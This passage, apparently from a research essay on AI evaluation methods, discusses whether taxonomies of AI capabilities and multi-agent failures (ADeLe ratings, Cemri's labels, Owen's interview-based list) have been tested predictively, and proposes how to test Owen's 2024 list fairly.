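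Some existing work comes close to this comparison. The ADeLe demand ratings helped predict success on new benchmarks, but the scales came mainly from the literature, and the classifier was trained on the same models' earlier answers. Cemri and colleagues tried their labels on new systems, which tests whether the labels fit failures that have already happened. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that researchers could predict those failures from a system's specification. However, it matched three failures to the list only after seeing them, and one had no clear match.

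Owen, Forethought, Field and colleagues, and AISI did not test their lists this way. Such a test may exist for another interview-based list, but none has come to light. Someone could still test Owen's list, because its wording has been public since August 2024 and nobody can change it to fit the results. Turning an entry such as "deep reasoning" into a rating scale would be difficult, since anyone who knows about the proofs of 2026 might define the entry to exclude them. The people who write the scale should therefore work only from the 2024 interviews, and others should apply it to tasks that no model has attempted.
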